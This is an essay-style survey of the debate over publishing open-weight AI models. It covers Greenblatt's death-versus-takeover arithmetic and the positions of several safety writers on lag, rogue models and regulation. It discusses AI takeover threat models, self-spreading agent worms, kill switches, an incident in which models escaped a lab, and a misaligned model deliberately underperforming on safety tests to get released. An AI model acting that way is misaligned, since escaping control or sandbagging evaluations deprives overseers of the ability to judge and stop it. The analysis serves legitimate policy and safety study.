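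One Just Security article opposes a rushed ban because a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and restrictions without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It recommends testing Chinese models, then setting standards for all models, then limiting who may host those that fail. It argues that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), also in Just Security, is closer to Amodei's position and suggests making market access for every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, depend on safety tests.

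### Competing with American open models

Another response to China is to publish better American models. The July letter presents a strong open ecosystem as the basis of American leadership and warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Interconnects also says American companies should keep making the best models, so that the United States can influence the technology and its values, but it opposes heavy restrictions on open models. If the United States banned Chinese models, it argues, American defenders would have to use closed models whose safeguards limit cyber tasks, while attackers abroad could still use the Chinese models to probe American systems.

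The same article welcomes a less obvious effect of open models, lower profits for the leading American laboratories. That leaves less money for the next model, slows progress and puts less power in the hands of a few companies. This is a benefit to somebody who fears those companies most, but it could be a drawback for somebody with Amodei's ranking, since the United States needs to stay ahead of China and the laboratories pay for much of its lead. McGuire similarly warns that American companies will not be able to justify spending billions on models that Chinese rivals copy for free through distillation. Interconnects accepts the slowdown because it expects America's larger capital markets to preserve the lead, though it does not treat this as certain.

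American open models still have to catch up with Chinese ones. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne. Just Security argues that Chinese models are displacing American open developers, so restrictions on Chinese models might give those developers room to grow. The restrictions might also push customers towards the closed American laboratories. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, calls those laboratories a duopoly in revenue and accuses them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Sacks and McGuire both worry about concentrated power, but in this dispute Sacks worries mainly about two American companies and McGuire about China.

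Publishing American models has a drawback for anyone who fears China, because its government can download them too. It would gain little from a model no better than the Chinese ones, but one well ahead of them could give it a real advantage. In the example at the start of this section, the author's total falls by 0.6 points if an American release cuts the foreign risk by 10% because customers abandon Chinese models. The total rises by 1.4 points if the release instead raises the foreign risk by 10% because the rival government gains a better model than it could build. Two people with the same ranking, and even the same numbers, could therefore disagree about that release. Interconnects supports open models but considers it safest for the strongest models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear.

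## Why would someone who expects deaths from open weights not campaign against them?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects about 100,000 deaths a year on average from open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He still thinks that publishing them probably does more good than harm, because he expects it to make a later AI takeover less likely. He set out this argument on 9 June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, where he writes that his view is "determined substantially by what most concerns me".

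When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could not rule out that the model significantly helped people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought other companies had similar models or soon would. The release led him to ask whether publishing the weights of such a model would be bad, and whether people should campaign against it.

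### The death estimate

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI dangers at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. These estimates don't fully divide the risk by type. He measures biological misuse in deaths a year rather than as a probability of catastrophe, and he mentions coups carried out with AI but gives no figure for power concentration.

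The 100,000 figure is how many more deaths he expects each year if developers publish models at this level than if nobody does and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take either a rise of about 0.33 points or some chance of much deadlier pandemics. He does expect the harm to come largely from rare, extreme events.

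He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. A few early attacks with heavy press coverage might also inspire imitators, as he thinks mass shootings do.

One reader of the post thought the 0.1% estimate was too low. Another criticized it as too high, pointing out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause great damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but replied that nobody can be confident there will be no competent attempts, and that a few are enough to justify such low probabilities. A third reader calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. With today's population that would be 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's figure amounts to an increase of about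 4%. That reader had little idea whether 4% was too low or too high.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected more capable language models to raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic by 1.2 percentage points. By a rough calculation, for that rise to cause 100,000 deaths a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 8 million people, well below the toll of COVID-19. But open weights would account for only part of that rise.

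### Why ordinary benefits cannot pay for the deaths

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to cover the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For ordinary benefits to offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as closed services. He doubts that it would, so he would consider release harmful if it had no effect on later dangers.

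Greenblatt's support for open weights therefore depends on his pessimism about AI. He says that accepting these deaths probably would not make sense if he thought governments and companies would handle future risks reasonably. Somebody who accepted his estimate of 100,000 deaths but thought AI takeover very unlikely should oppose release. In his argument, a greater fear of takeover is a reason to publish models, although people often assume that those who fear superintelligence most will be the keenest to keep models closed.

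### How small a benefit would be enough?

Greenblatt does not calculate how much open releases would have to reduce takeover risk to outweigh the deaths they cause, but his numbers are enough to work it out. With 8 billion people alive, 100,000 deaths are equivalent to a change of 0.00125 percentage points, or one in 80,000, in the chance that everyone dies. A year of open releases that lowered that chance by more than this would prevent more deaths than it caused.

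The table shows how far open-weight releases would have to reduce expected deaths from later AI to offset 100,000 biological deaths in a year. Only the first row uses Greenblatt's estimate.

| Expected share of humanity killed by later AI | Expected deaths | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0.006% |
| 2% | 160 million | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1.25% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 12.5% |

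If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, almost any real contribution to safety would be enough to outweigh the deaths expected from open weights. If it is 0.01%, the level below which Yann LeCun puts it, open weights would have to reduce the risk by an eighth every year, which is hard to imagine. These figures include only deaths. Greenblatt also cares that takeover would end human influence over the future, and including that loss would make the necessary reduction even smaller.

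But by the same arithmetic, a tiny increase in the chance that everyone dies matters as much as a tiny decrease. If a year of releases lowered that chance by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives on average, eight times the estimated 100,000 biological deaths. If it raised the chance by the same amount, it would cause 800,000 deaths on average, in addition to the 100,000. Doubling or halving the biological estimate would matter much less than getting the direction of this effect wrong.

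Greenblatt doesn't need to be certain that release lowers the risk. If release changes the risk by 0.01 percentage points in either direction, the expected benefit exceeds the deaths once he is more than about 56% confident that it lowers the risk. If the change is 0.1 points, 51% is enough. Someone who was 50% confident would expect no benefit to offset the deaths and would oppose release. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore rests on a modest lean, which he acknowledges he does not fully justify in the post. He says a full justification would depend on difficult estimates of what extra safety research and public awareness are worth.

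### How far do open weights help safety research?

The main benefit Greenblatt sees in open weights is alignment research outside the AI companies. With the weights, outsiders can fine-tune a model however they like, for example by training it to deceive people and then checking whether a monitoring system notices. They can also use a version that never refuses, and study the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Companies that sell closed models usually don't let customers do all of this.

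One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, V3 and R1. They mostly worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. The reader's argument was that developers could therefore keep the largest models closed with little loss to research. Small models will take longer to become useful to bioterrorists, and developers would lose fewer customers by removing biology from their training data, because customers who need that knowledge would buy a larger model. Greenblatt replied that people do use the 70-billion-parameter Llama, that they would increasingly use somewhat bigger models, and that models of that size can come fairly close to the frontier.

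This objection matters only if large models contribute almost nothing to safety research. Suppose that a year of open releases, large and small, lowers the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points through safety research, which is equivalent to saving 4 million lives. If large models account for a tenth of that benefit, publishing them saves 400,000 lives and causes 100,000 deaths. If they account for a hundredth, publishing them saves only 40,000 lives, fewer than the 100,000 lost.

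Researchers have used larger open models since then. Yong and colleagues (2026), for example, examined how easily someone could strip the safeguards from Kimi K2.5. But that study measured a danger created by publishing the weights, so it is weak evidence that release makes AI safer overall. Much other work still uses small models, including the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Some research also needs the training data. Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo among the models that come with their training data. A safety researcher may learn more from one of those than from the weights of a far stronger model.

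Companies could also provide much of the benefit of open weights without publishing them. Greenblatt says that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of publishing weights. The AI company Thinking Machines, which publishes its Inkling models, argues that safe open weights let many people work on safety, but its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also recommends staged releases to prepare for wider openness. If vetted researchers received the weights first and that proved enough for their work, full publication would need another justification.

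Greenblatt thinks a second benefit of open weights is that they make society more aware of what AI can do and of its risks, which would also help against coups. He does not explain why they would raise awareness more than closed chatbots, which far more people use. One possible reason is that outsiders can demonstrate a danger on an open model without its developer's permission.

Other effects push the opposite way. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad on balance. More speculatively, he suggests that open weights might slow the leading companies by reducing their revenue and investment, an effect that Interconnects welcomes as a check on corporate power.

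One reader suggested a more direct route from release to catastrophe, in which a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on its safety tests, so that its developer releases it without realising what it can do, and might then spread copies of itself. Greenblatt's argument allows for this, since he acknowledges that companies may underestimate a model. By the arithmetic above, if this had a one-in-80,000 chance each year of causing extinction, it would add as many expected deaths as all the bioterrorism he predicts.

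### Why he doesn't campaign for or against release

Greenblatt stops short of saying that people should lobby for open weights because release would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future danger, and because he thinks other causes are a better use of effort. He also calls it unilateral and aggressive for a company to publish a model that may be above this threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, makes the decision.

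He advises people who fear takeover most not to campaign against release either. If release lowers the risk they care about, telling the public that it does net harm would be wrong in their own view. It would also start a draining political fight, since many influential people favor open weights.

By advocacy he means organised pressure, such as lobbying, newspaper articles and campaigns among laboratory staff. He doesn't object to people saying they consider a release unacceptably dangerous, and he wants them to press companies to keep their promises and not mislead the public. Under these rules, a critic may accuse a company of breaking a promise not to publish a model that dangerous, but shouldn't say that the release itself did net harm. A critic may also call a company's biological tests shoddy, but shouldn't demand that it lower the level of danger at which it stops publishing weights.

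Some people argue for opposing early releases to set a precedent before models become more dangerous. Greenblatt finds this unpersuasive because it means fighting hard, for a doubtful gain, for a demand one only half believes in. He also guesses that big companies and governments probably won't want to publish weights once a model is dangerous enough for him to oppose its release. A reader replied that some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that the public trusts them after something goes wrong.

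Scott Alexander reaches a similar position for a different reason. In an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, he writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral about open weights, and that he is neutral too. He thinks people should spend political capital on prevention only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He puts AI takeover in that category, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking with open models, which might cost billions of dollars but would then provoke a government response. He also excludes bioterrorism, arguing that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill few people and lead to a ban.

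Greenblatt's estimate makes that last step doubtful. If most of the expected deaths come from a rare pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, the first successful attack could be that pandemic, with no smaller one before it as a warning. Alexander similarly acknowledges that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try a smaller attack first. Greenblatt also worries that publicity about early attacks will attract imitators, while Alexander expects it to bring regulation, and both could happen.

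### What he still asks of developers

Greenblatt thinks it would be unacceptable for a company to publish such a model without seriously testing its biological abilities and trying to reduce the danger. He wants independent experts to check the tests and be free to comment in public. He thinks developers should at least filter virology out of the training data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third, even though attackers could undo it.

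He thinks strict screening, with proper identity checks on customers, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. If filtering halved the 100,000 deaths and screening then removed more than half of the rest, fewer than 25,000 would be left. He expects screening to be less effective once AI can help design new weapons.

### The test case of gpt-oss-120b

Two months later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and Greenblatt applied his reasoning to a real model. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), he estimated that the release would kill about 2,000 people in expectation but judged it good on balance. This time he tentatively supported the release, though the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it. He added that Redwood would probably find the model helpful for its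 own research, which gives him first-hand knowledge of the benefit but also a stake in it.

The estimated toll is a fiftieth of his earlier figure partly because he was counting only the deaths one release adds when other open models are already available. He said the toll would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer publishing weights. Fifty releases that each added as many deaths would bring the total back to 100,000. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that the model met OpenAI's own "high" threshold for these weapons. He largely accepted OpenAI's finding that it was little more dangerous than other open models, but thought the overall risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom among companies.

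Some readers thought even 2,000 was too high. One argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks and that it was too weak and unreliable to be dangerous. Greenblatt accepted that this might be true. Another reader, who had laboratory experience, pointed out that making a weapon takes manual skills that written tests can't measure, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample.

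### Have open models reached his limits?

Greenblatt said in 2025 that he would probably oppose open weights once models could speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could replicate and adapt autonomously. He also thought release would probably become harmful once AI could significantly help people develop new biological weapons faster, though he was less sure of this. He opposed releases that would reveal important algorithmic advances that leading competitors did not already know.

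His estimates suggest that even the best closed models were below the research limit in early 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the start of April, he judged that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work as if they were 1.6 times faster. That is more than 1.5, but engineering is only one part of research, and he estimated that AI sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. He attributes perhaps 60–80% of that progress to better algorithms. If the whole speed-up came through algorithms, algorithms were improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI. Open models were months behind, so they were presumably further below the limit.

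Those estimates are now eight months old. By mid-April, Greenblatt had already shortened his forecast of the time until highly capable AI, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21*. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches closed models from early September, five months after Greenblatt wrote. Open models may therefore have passed 1.5 by now, but his April figures are too old to show whether they have. Even if they have, publishing one would not speed up a leading laboratory that already has something better, but it would speed up the companies behind and so tighten the race, as Bostrom feared.

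The replication limit looks closer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that a self-spreading program built on a small open-weight model moved through a realistic test network without using any outside service that somebody could monitor or switch off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to deploy such agents. Greenblatt's limit requires a system to adapt and keep itself going as well as copy itself, so a program that people launch in a test network meets only part of it.

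Greenblatt does not return to open weights in his April essay, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind. But the essay suggests that the situation he imagined in 2025 is close or has already arrived. He thought the best AIs, without their safeguards, would probably give serious help to would-be bioterrorists who had little expertise but were very good at using language models, though nobody knew how much help. Open models have since reached a similar general level, and users can remove their safeguards. If the models' biological skills have kept pace, the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year may now apply to models that anyone can download.

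In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he said he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. At that speed, an open model three months behind would be as outdated as one 12 to 15 months behind today, and outside researchers would be studying old systems when safety mattered most. Most of the benefit Greenblatt hopes for would therefore have to come before then, during the same years he expects the deaths.

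His guess that companies will stop publishing dangerous models is also unconfirmed. Lambert's timeline lists seven key open-weight models between July 2025 and August 2026, from Kimi K2 to GLM-5.3, and all but gpt-oss came from Chinese developers. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If Chinese companies keep publishing models after they exceed Greenblatt's limits, he would consider the releases harmful, but an American campaign against open weights could do little to stop them.

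## Why do other authors who fear misalignment most disagree with one another?

Ryan Greenblatt fears AI takeover most and thinks open weights probably make it less likely. Other authors with a similar main fear are neutral about open weights, support them with conditions, or call the most capable ones unsafe. In the worked example, the author who fears misalignment favours release only if it cuts misalignment risk by more than 2.5%, so a small disagreement about that effect can put two people who share this fear on opposite sides. The five authors discussed here disagree about how much time the lag between closed and open models gives society to react, what a rogue open model could do, whether open competition slows the leading labs, and how governments respond to a first disaster.

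### The authors and their positions

Scott Alexander comes closest to giving a numerical risk split. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's future, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a biological or nuclear catastrophe on the way. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%). He doesn't divide those points among the causes, but misalignment is his largest danger as long as partial misalignment accounts for more than two of them.

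In his August essay on open weights in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but would rather let events show this than spend effort on a ban. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point about users owning their AI. He would still back good policies that happen to harm open weights, provided the people advocating those policies openly admit the harm.

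Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, explained his position in a short series of posts in 2024. He began with a strong presumption in favour of open source, because it has driven technical progress for decades and helped researchers study the inside of models. His long-term worry was that AI would help people invent new weapons of mass destruction, and that human bodies would remain easy targets however well societies protected their infrastructure. He also took rogue AI seriously, but worried more about AIs seizing power from inside influential institutions than about AIs escaping onto the internet. Because he discussed both risks without giving probabilities, it is partly an inference that he fears misalignment most. He wrote that open models would ideally trail closed ones by a year or two, as he thought they already did.

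In the early 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Andrew Dickson argues that losing control of an open model is at least as dangerous as losing control of a model inside a lab, and much harder to prevent. But Dickson also calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open models yet. Dickson wants researchers to look for alternatives to regulation while there is time. The essay gives no probabilities.

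The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has put his p(doom) at around 70%, without dividing it among the dangers. In July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, he estimated in *On Kimi K3* that there was a 10% chance people would regret the release and about a 2% chance it would prove a rather serious mistake. If ten such releases each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be about 18%. Mowshowitz also expects later models to be more dangerous. Soon afterwards, he wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight frontier models "are unsafe and nothing can fix this", since anyone can remove their restrictions. He leaves open whether the benefits might justify the danger, and accepts that someone who expects very powerful AI can support open models up to some level of ability. He opposes banning Chinese open models in the United States, though he would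 consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure.

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that helped create the field of AI alignment. According to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he told a parliamentary committee that racing towards superintelligence with anything like today's methods would by default end in loss of control and probably human extinction, though he gave no probability of his own. His argument about open models was mainly about misuse. He asked whether anyone would want a model to be open source if it could help discover drugs but also help someone create an extraordinarily powerful biological weapon. He said that publishing such models indefinitely could make the world unstable. He would publish every model that doesn't carry such risks.

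Bourgon mainly calls for an international halt to the race, enforced through control over specialised chips and large data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out such a plan for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their plan would stop dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. In late 2026 MIRI also published a memo warning that AI agents will soon be able to support themselves outside human control, so governments may not be able to shut them down. Bourgon still ranks misalignment first, and his testimony treats open weights as a secondary question.

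### Does the lag leave time to react?

Dickson spent a week in August 2024 at Constellation, a research centre whose members study how to keep control of AI systems, and asked several of them why they worked almost entirely on models inside labs. Most answered that the strongest models would stay well ahead of open ones, so dangerous behaviour would appear first in a lab and the world would have time to stop the release of open models that could do the same.

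Alexander uses a version of this argument. He estimates that open models lag about six months behind closed ones and expects the gap to stay that size. If the closed models are aligned, they can use those months to warn people, prepare defences and plan. He defines a sufficiently advanced AI as one that could produce a century of technological progress in a year, so a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of technology. An aligned AI with that lead could probably deal with anything people built on open weights, but a parliament would still have only six months to respond.

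Alexander's argument depends on the leading closed models being aligned, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to align AI. He concludes that open models can't undermine alignment that the labs haven't achieved. A pessimist might reply that if the closed models are misaligned, the lag between them and open models would only show people the danger sooner, without giving them a trustworthy AI to deal with it.

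Dickson thinks the warning may never come, or may change nothing:

- Labs may not report a serious problem. In early 2025 Anthropic's own policy promised summaries of safety tests only for models it had deployed.
- Researchers have not agreed on what evidence would count as serious.
- One developer that keeps publishing is enough to keep the danger in place.
- Governments have made no commitment to step in, and a ban would have to be global.

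The Hugging Face attack supports the first of these points. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so a promise limited to deployed models would not have covered it. The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, which didn't yet know whose models were responsible. The third point has also held up. Zvi notes that Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review. Alexander's side can point to the Chinese government, which Zvi thinks supports open models while its companies are behind but is ready to restrict them suddenly, as it restricted daily life during the COVID-19 pandemic.

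When Dickson called open models' lag too short for legislation, Epoch AI's estimate was about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. Most 2026 estimates are between three and seven months. These estimates support both Alexander's claim that open models remain behind and Dickson's claim that governments will not have time to negotiate and enforce global rules.

The lag can also overstate how much time there is, because published weights can gain abilities later. One reader of Dickson's essay gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, before anyone knew how to train models to reason at length. Seven months later, researchers published about 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, which anyone could use to cheaply turn Llama into a reasoning model. A test on the day of release would have missed that ability. The reader concluded that rules should depend on the computing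 power used in training and on how well a model predicts text, since both indicate what abilities people might later add to it. Another reader doubted that policymakers would ever adopt the second measure.

Ngo proposes a deliberate delay. If open models seemed about to catch up, he would require developers to give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights, perhaps through a monitored service. Researchers who find a software flaw follow a similar custom, keeping it private until the company has had time to repair it. Ngo took the idea from another researcher, Sam Marks, but insisted on a fixed length because red tape and special interests could easily prolong an open-ended process.

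Open models have not overtaken closed ones, but the lag is now much shorter than the one to two years Ngo wanted. By his reasoning, he should probably now want the disclosure period introduced sooner than he did in 2024, though this is an inference. K3 had an accidental version of this period in the eleven days before Moonshot published the weights, when the British and American testers made their preliminary assessment. That was long enough to measure some of the danger, but too short for most organisations to find and repair their weaknesses.

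A longer disclosure period would help against hacking but do less against biological weapons. Defences against biological weapons take years to build, as Anthropic argues using the example of the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Ngo's disclosure period would therefore do least to address his main worry, new weapons that target human bodies.

### How much power could a rogue open model gain?

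Ngo expected misaligned open models to go rogue and perhaps spread across the internet, but thought they wouldn't gain much power that way. An AI that already works inside a government or a large company starts with access to money, staff and information, whereas an escaped copy has to steal or earn everything. So someone could support open weights and still worry a lot about takeover by closed models.

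Computing power limits an escaped copy of a large model. Hyperstack's setup for K3 costs about $46,000 a month, so a rogue copy would need to rent or hijack 3,200 chips to run a hundred installations, and renting them would cost roughly $4.6 million a month. A successful criminal operation might manage that, but the leading labs use vastly more computing power. One reader of Dickson's essay pointed out, though, that giving instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help with laboratory errors takes almost no computing power. Scarce chips would therefore restrain a rogue AI that tried to outcompete human institutions much more than one that tried to start an epidemic.

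Dickson answers that somebody will attempt every possible use of AI agents at least once. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It failed because the technology was primitive. Dickson also expects models to become able to improve themselves, and thinks losing control of a single one anywhere could then be catastrophic for everyone.

Alexander argues that most people can run an open model but can't improve it the way a frontier lab could. That is becoming less true. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes Locus, an automated AI researcher from the start-up Intology. It scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model's performance. Locus beat the agents built on frontier models, and with huge amounts of computing power it also beat the human baseline. AI can therefore already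 do some of the work of improving an open model, but large labs still have an advantage because the work takes so much computing power.

Another reply to Dickson came from a reader who studies how developers can keep control of misaligned AI. This reader wasn't certain that every developer would use good safety techniques, but thought that even if some misaligned AIs had no safeguards, the world would be safer if the more powerful developers had aligned or controlled their own models. Those models could fend off attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. Zvi doubts that this can last. He thinks people can't rely on markets, or on defences against a few foreseeable attacks, once sufficiently advanced AIs with no enforced safeguards are widespread.

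The evidence so far mostly supports Ngo about current models. Axios reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The report came out before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack supports Ngo's view that rogue AIs inside powerful organisations are the greater worry, since the models escaped from inside a leading closed lab.

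After the attack, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the rogue model. Nobody could do that to an open model that thousands of people had downloaded. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that even closed systems have no single off switch, because the strongest ones run across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour and cut off an agent's resources, but a person running a downloaded model can leave all of them out.

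The experiments with self-spreading programs built on open models give some support to Dickson's view, but they do not show that such a program could earn or steal enough to keep running while people tried to remove it. MIRI expects agents to be able to do this soon, and if they can, Ngo's 2024 judgement will need revising.

### Does open competition slow the leading labs or speed up the race?

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued, as Interconnects does, that open weights slow AI progress by making investment in frontier models less profitable. He thought this should trouble people who support open weights and want faster progress. For someone who fears misalignment most, it would be a reason to support open weights, because slower progress gives alignment researchers more time.

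Zvi agrees that if every lab had to publish its frontier models, the loss of profit would probably be the main effect and would slow progress. But he thinks open releases also help other developers catch up, and that this has mattered historically. Ball's argument is about how fast the leading models improve, but a developer a year behind moves faster if it adopts a published model. Someone who fears takeover has to decide which effect matters more, because a slower leader with more competitors close behind might have no more time for safety than before.

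Alexander's estimates suggest that the effect of open release on the AI race could outweigh its effect on bioterrorism, in either direction. He thinks that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushed along. If open competition pushed the leading lab a twentieth of the way from the careful case towards the rushed one, the risk would rise by one point. That is 800 times the risk from the 100,000 deaths a year that Greenblatt expects, which are equivalent to 0.00125 points. If open models instead reduced investment and gave researchers more time, a shift of the same size would lower the risk by one point.

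The market evidence from 2026 is mixed. On the day investors reacted to K3, shares in Google fell 4.4%, SpaceX 3.1% and Nvidia more than 2%, so some investors apparently expected open models to hurt the leaders. But Nvidia was soon in talks to guarantee $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion. K3 was also only modestly cheaper than the leading closed models, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Zvi would pay ten times as much for the best closed models on a large share of tasks. Cheap open models may cut the leaders' profits on routine work without stopping them from paying for the next generation. If so, the slowdown that Ball describes was still small in 2026.

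Open models could matter more if the leading developers agreed to slow down. Willison records that on 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public request to the US government. If the leading developers halved their speed and open developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear within a year. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* argues that AI 2027, a well-known forecast, ignores open models, and that they may be much riskier in the branch of the forecast where developers slow down to make AI safe.

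But open developers might not keep up their current pace. Zvi thinks the Chinese labs deliberately follow the American ones, partly by distilling their models, and that they would need a difficult and expensive change of strategy to lead, even if the Americans stopped completely. K3 is evidence for his view, because it sometimes claims to be Claude and its reasoning follows patterns typical of Anthropic's models. If the leaders slowed down, the lag would therefore shrink for a while, and then the followers would probably slow down too. Anyone who agrees with Zvi has less reason to fear that open weights would make a pause impossible.

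### Do early disasters bring regulation in time?

Alexander's neutrality depends on governments reacting strongly to a first, small disaster. He cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the public resists preparing for a danger but overreacts once it strikes. He also expects AI to make biological attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make the first attack less likely to be the worst.

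In June, Alexander gave only a 50% chance that a disaster or near-disaster would frighten people as much as 9/11 or the start of the pandemic before AI became unstoppable. One reason for his doubt was that a superintelligent AI could emerge in a lab and wait for a good time to act. He also said that governments would ban open-source AI after the first such scare, unless it had already become too expensive. In August he predicted that a much smaller event, two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack, would be enough. His plan of waiting for events fails in about half of the futures he imagines if it takes a shock as big as he described in June, and less often if the smaller event is enough.

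Zvi also expects smaller disasters to come first, probably through deliberate misuse, and calls this good news because it gives people a chance to react. But he thinks they probably won't react seriously until something catastrophic happens or people get badly hurt. He adds that a late reaction could be oppressive, because once dangerous models are on thousands of private computers, a government can control them only by watching people closely. He therefore argues that not releasing them would have left everyone freer.

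Dickson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of enforcement. Laws against pirating films and music have failed for decades to prevent widespread copying, and images of child sexual abuse remain available in most countries despite severe penalties. In 2023 Meta gave an early Llama model to selected researchers, and within a week its weights were on the message board 4chan. Dickson infers that a serious ban on possessing open models would need extreme surveillance and punishment, which the public would probably accept only after a global catastrophe. So even if Alexander's ban came in time, it might not remove the models that caused the disaster.

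The political response to the Hugging Face attack is the best test so far, and it gives some support to both sides. Within weeks, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access to it, in a crisis. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, includes an emergency shutdown power. Alexander was right that an incident can quickly produce proposals.

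But the Kill Switch Act covers only models that companies host, and nobody could build such a switch into weights that people have already downloaded. Closed models caused the attack, so legislators unsurprisingly targeted them. The attack also did little to turn companies against open weights. The industry's open letter supporting open weights appeared eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and OpenAI later signed it. When reporters asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings with members of Congress, he said "not really". Zvi took the reaction as further evidence that people won't act until something worse happens.

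The American government acted fast against closed models in June, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. This supports Alexander's prediction of panic, but the order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. An order to stop people from running a Chinese model on their own machines would be far harder to enforce. The attack is therefore some evidence about whether governments will react, but almost none about whether their reaction to a disaster with open weights would work.

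Some people see early disasters as a reason to favour open weights. They argue that thousands of users with different motives will expose what an open model can do, whereas a closed model may look harmless only because its developer's safeguards are holding. On this view, open models somewhat behind the frontier let the world learn from smaller failures. Like Alexander's argument, this one works only if the first failures are small and people respond to them.

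### Which disagreements are about facts?

Ngo and Dickson's disagreement over rogue models is mostly factual, and future events could settle it. If an open-weight agent survived for months outside anyone's control, paid for its own computers and kept evading attempts to remove it, Ngo would have to give up his claim that such models gain little power. If strong open models kept spreading and defenders easily dealt with any that went rogue, Dickson's alarm would look misplaced. How competition from open models affects the leading labs is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer because no one can observe what those labs would have spent and risked without that competition.

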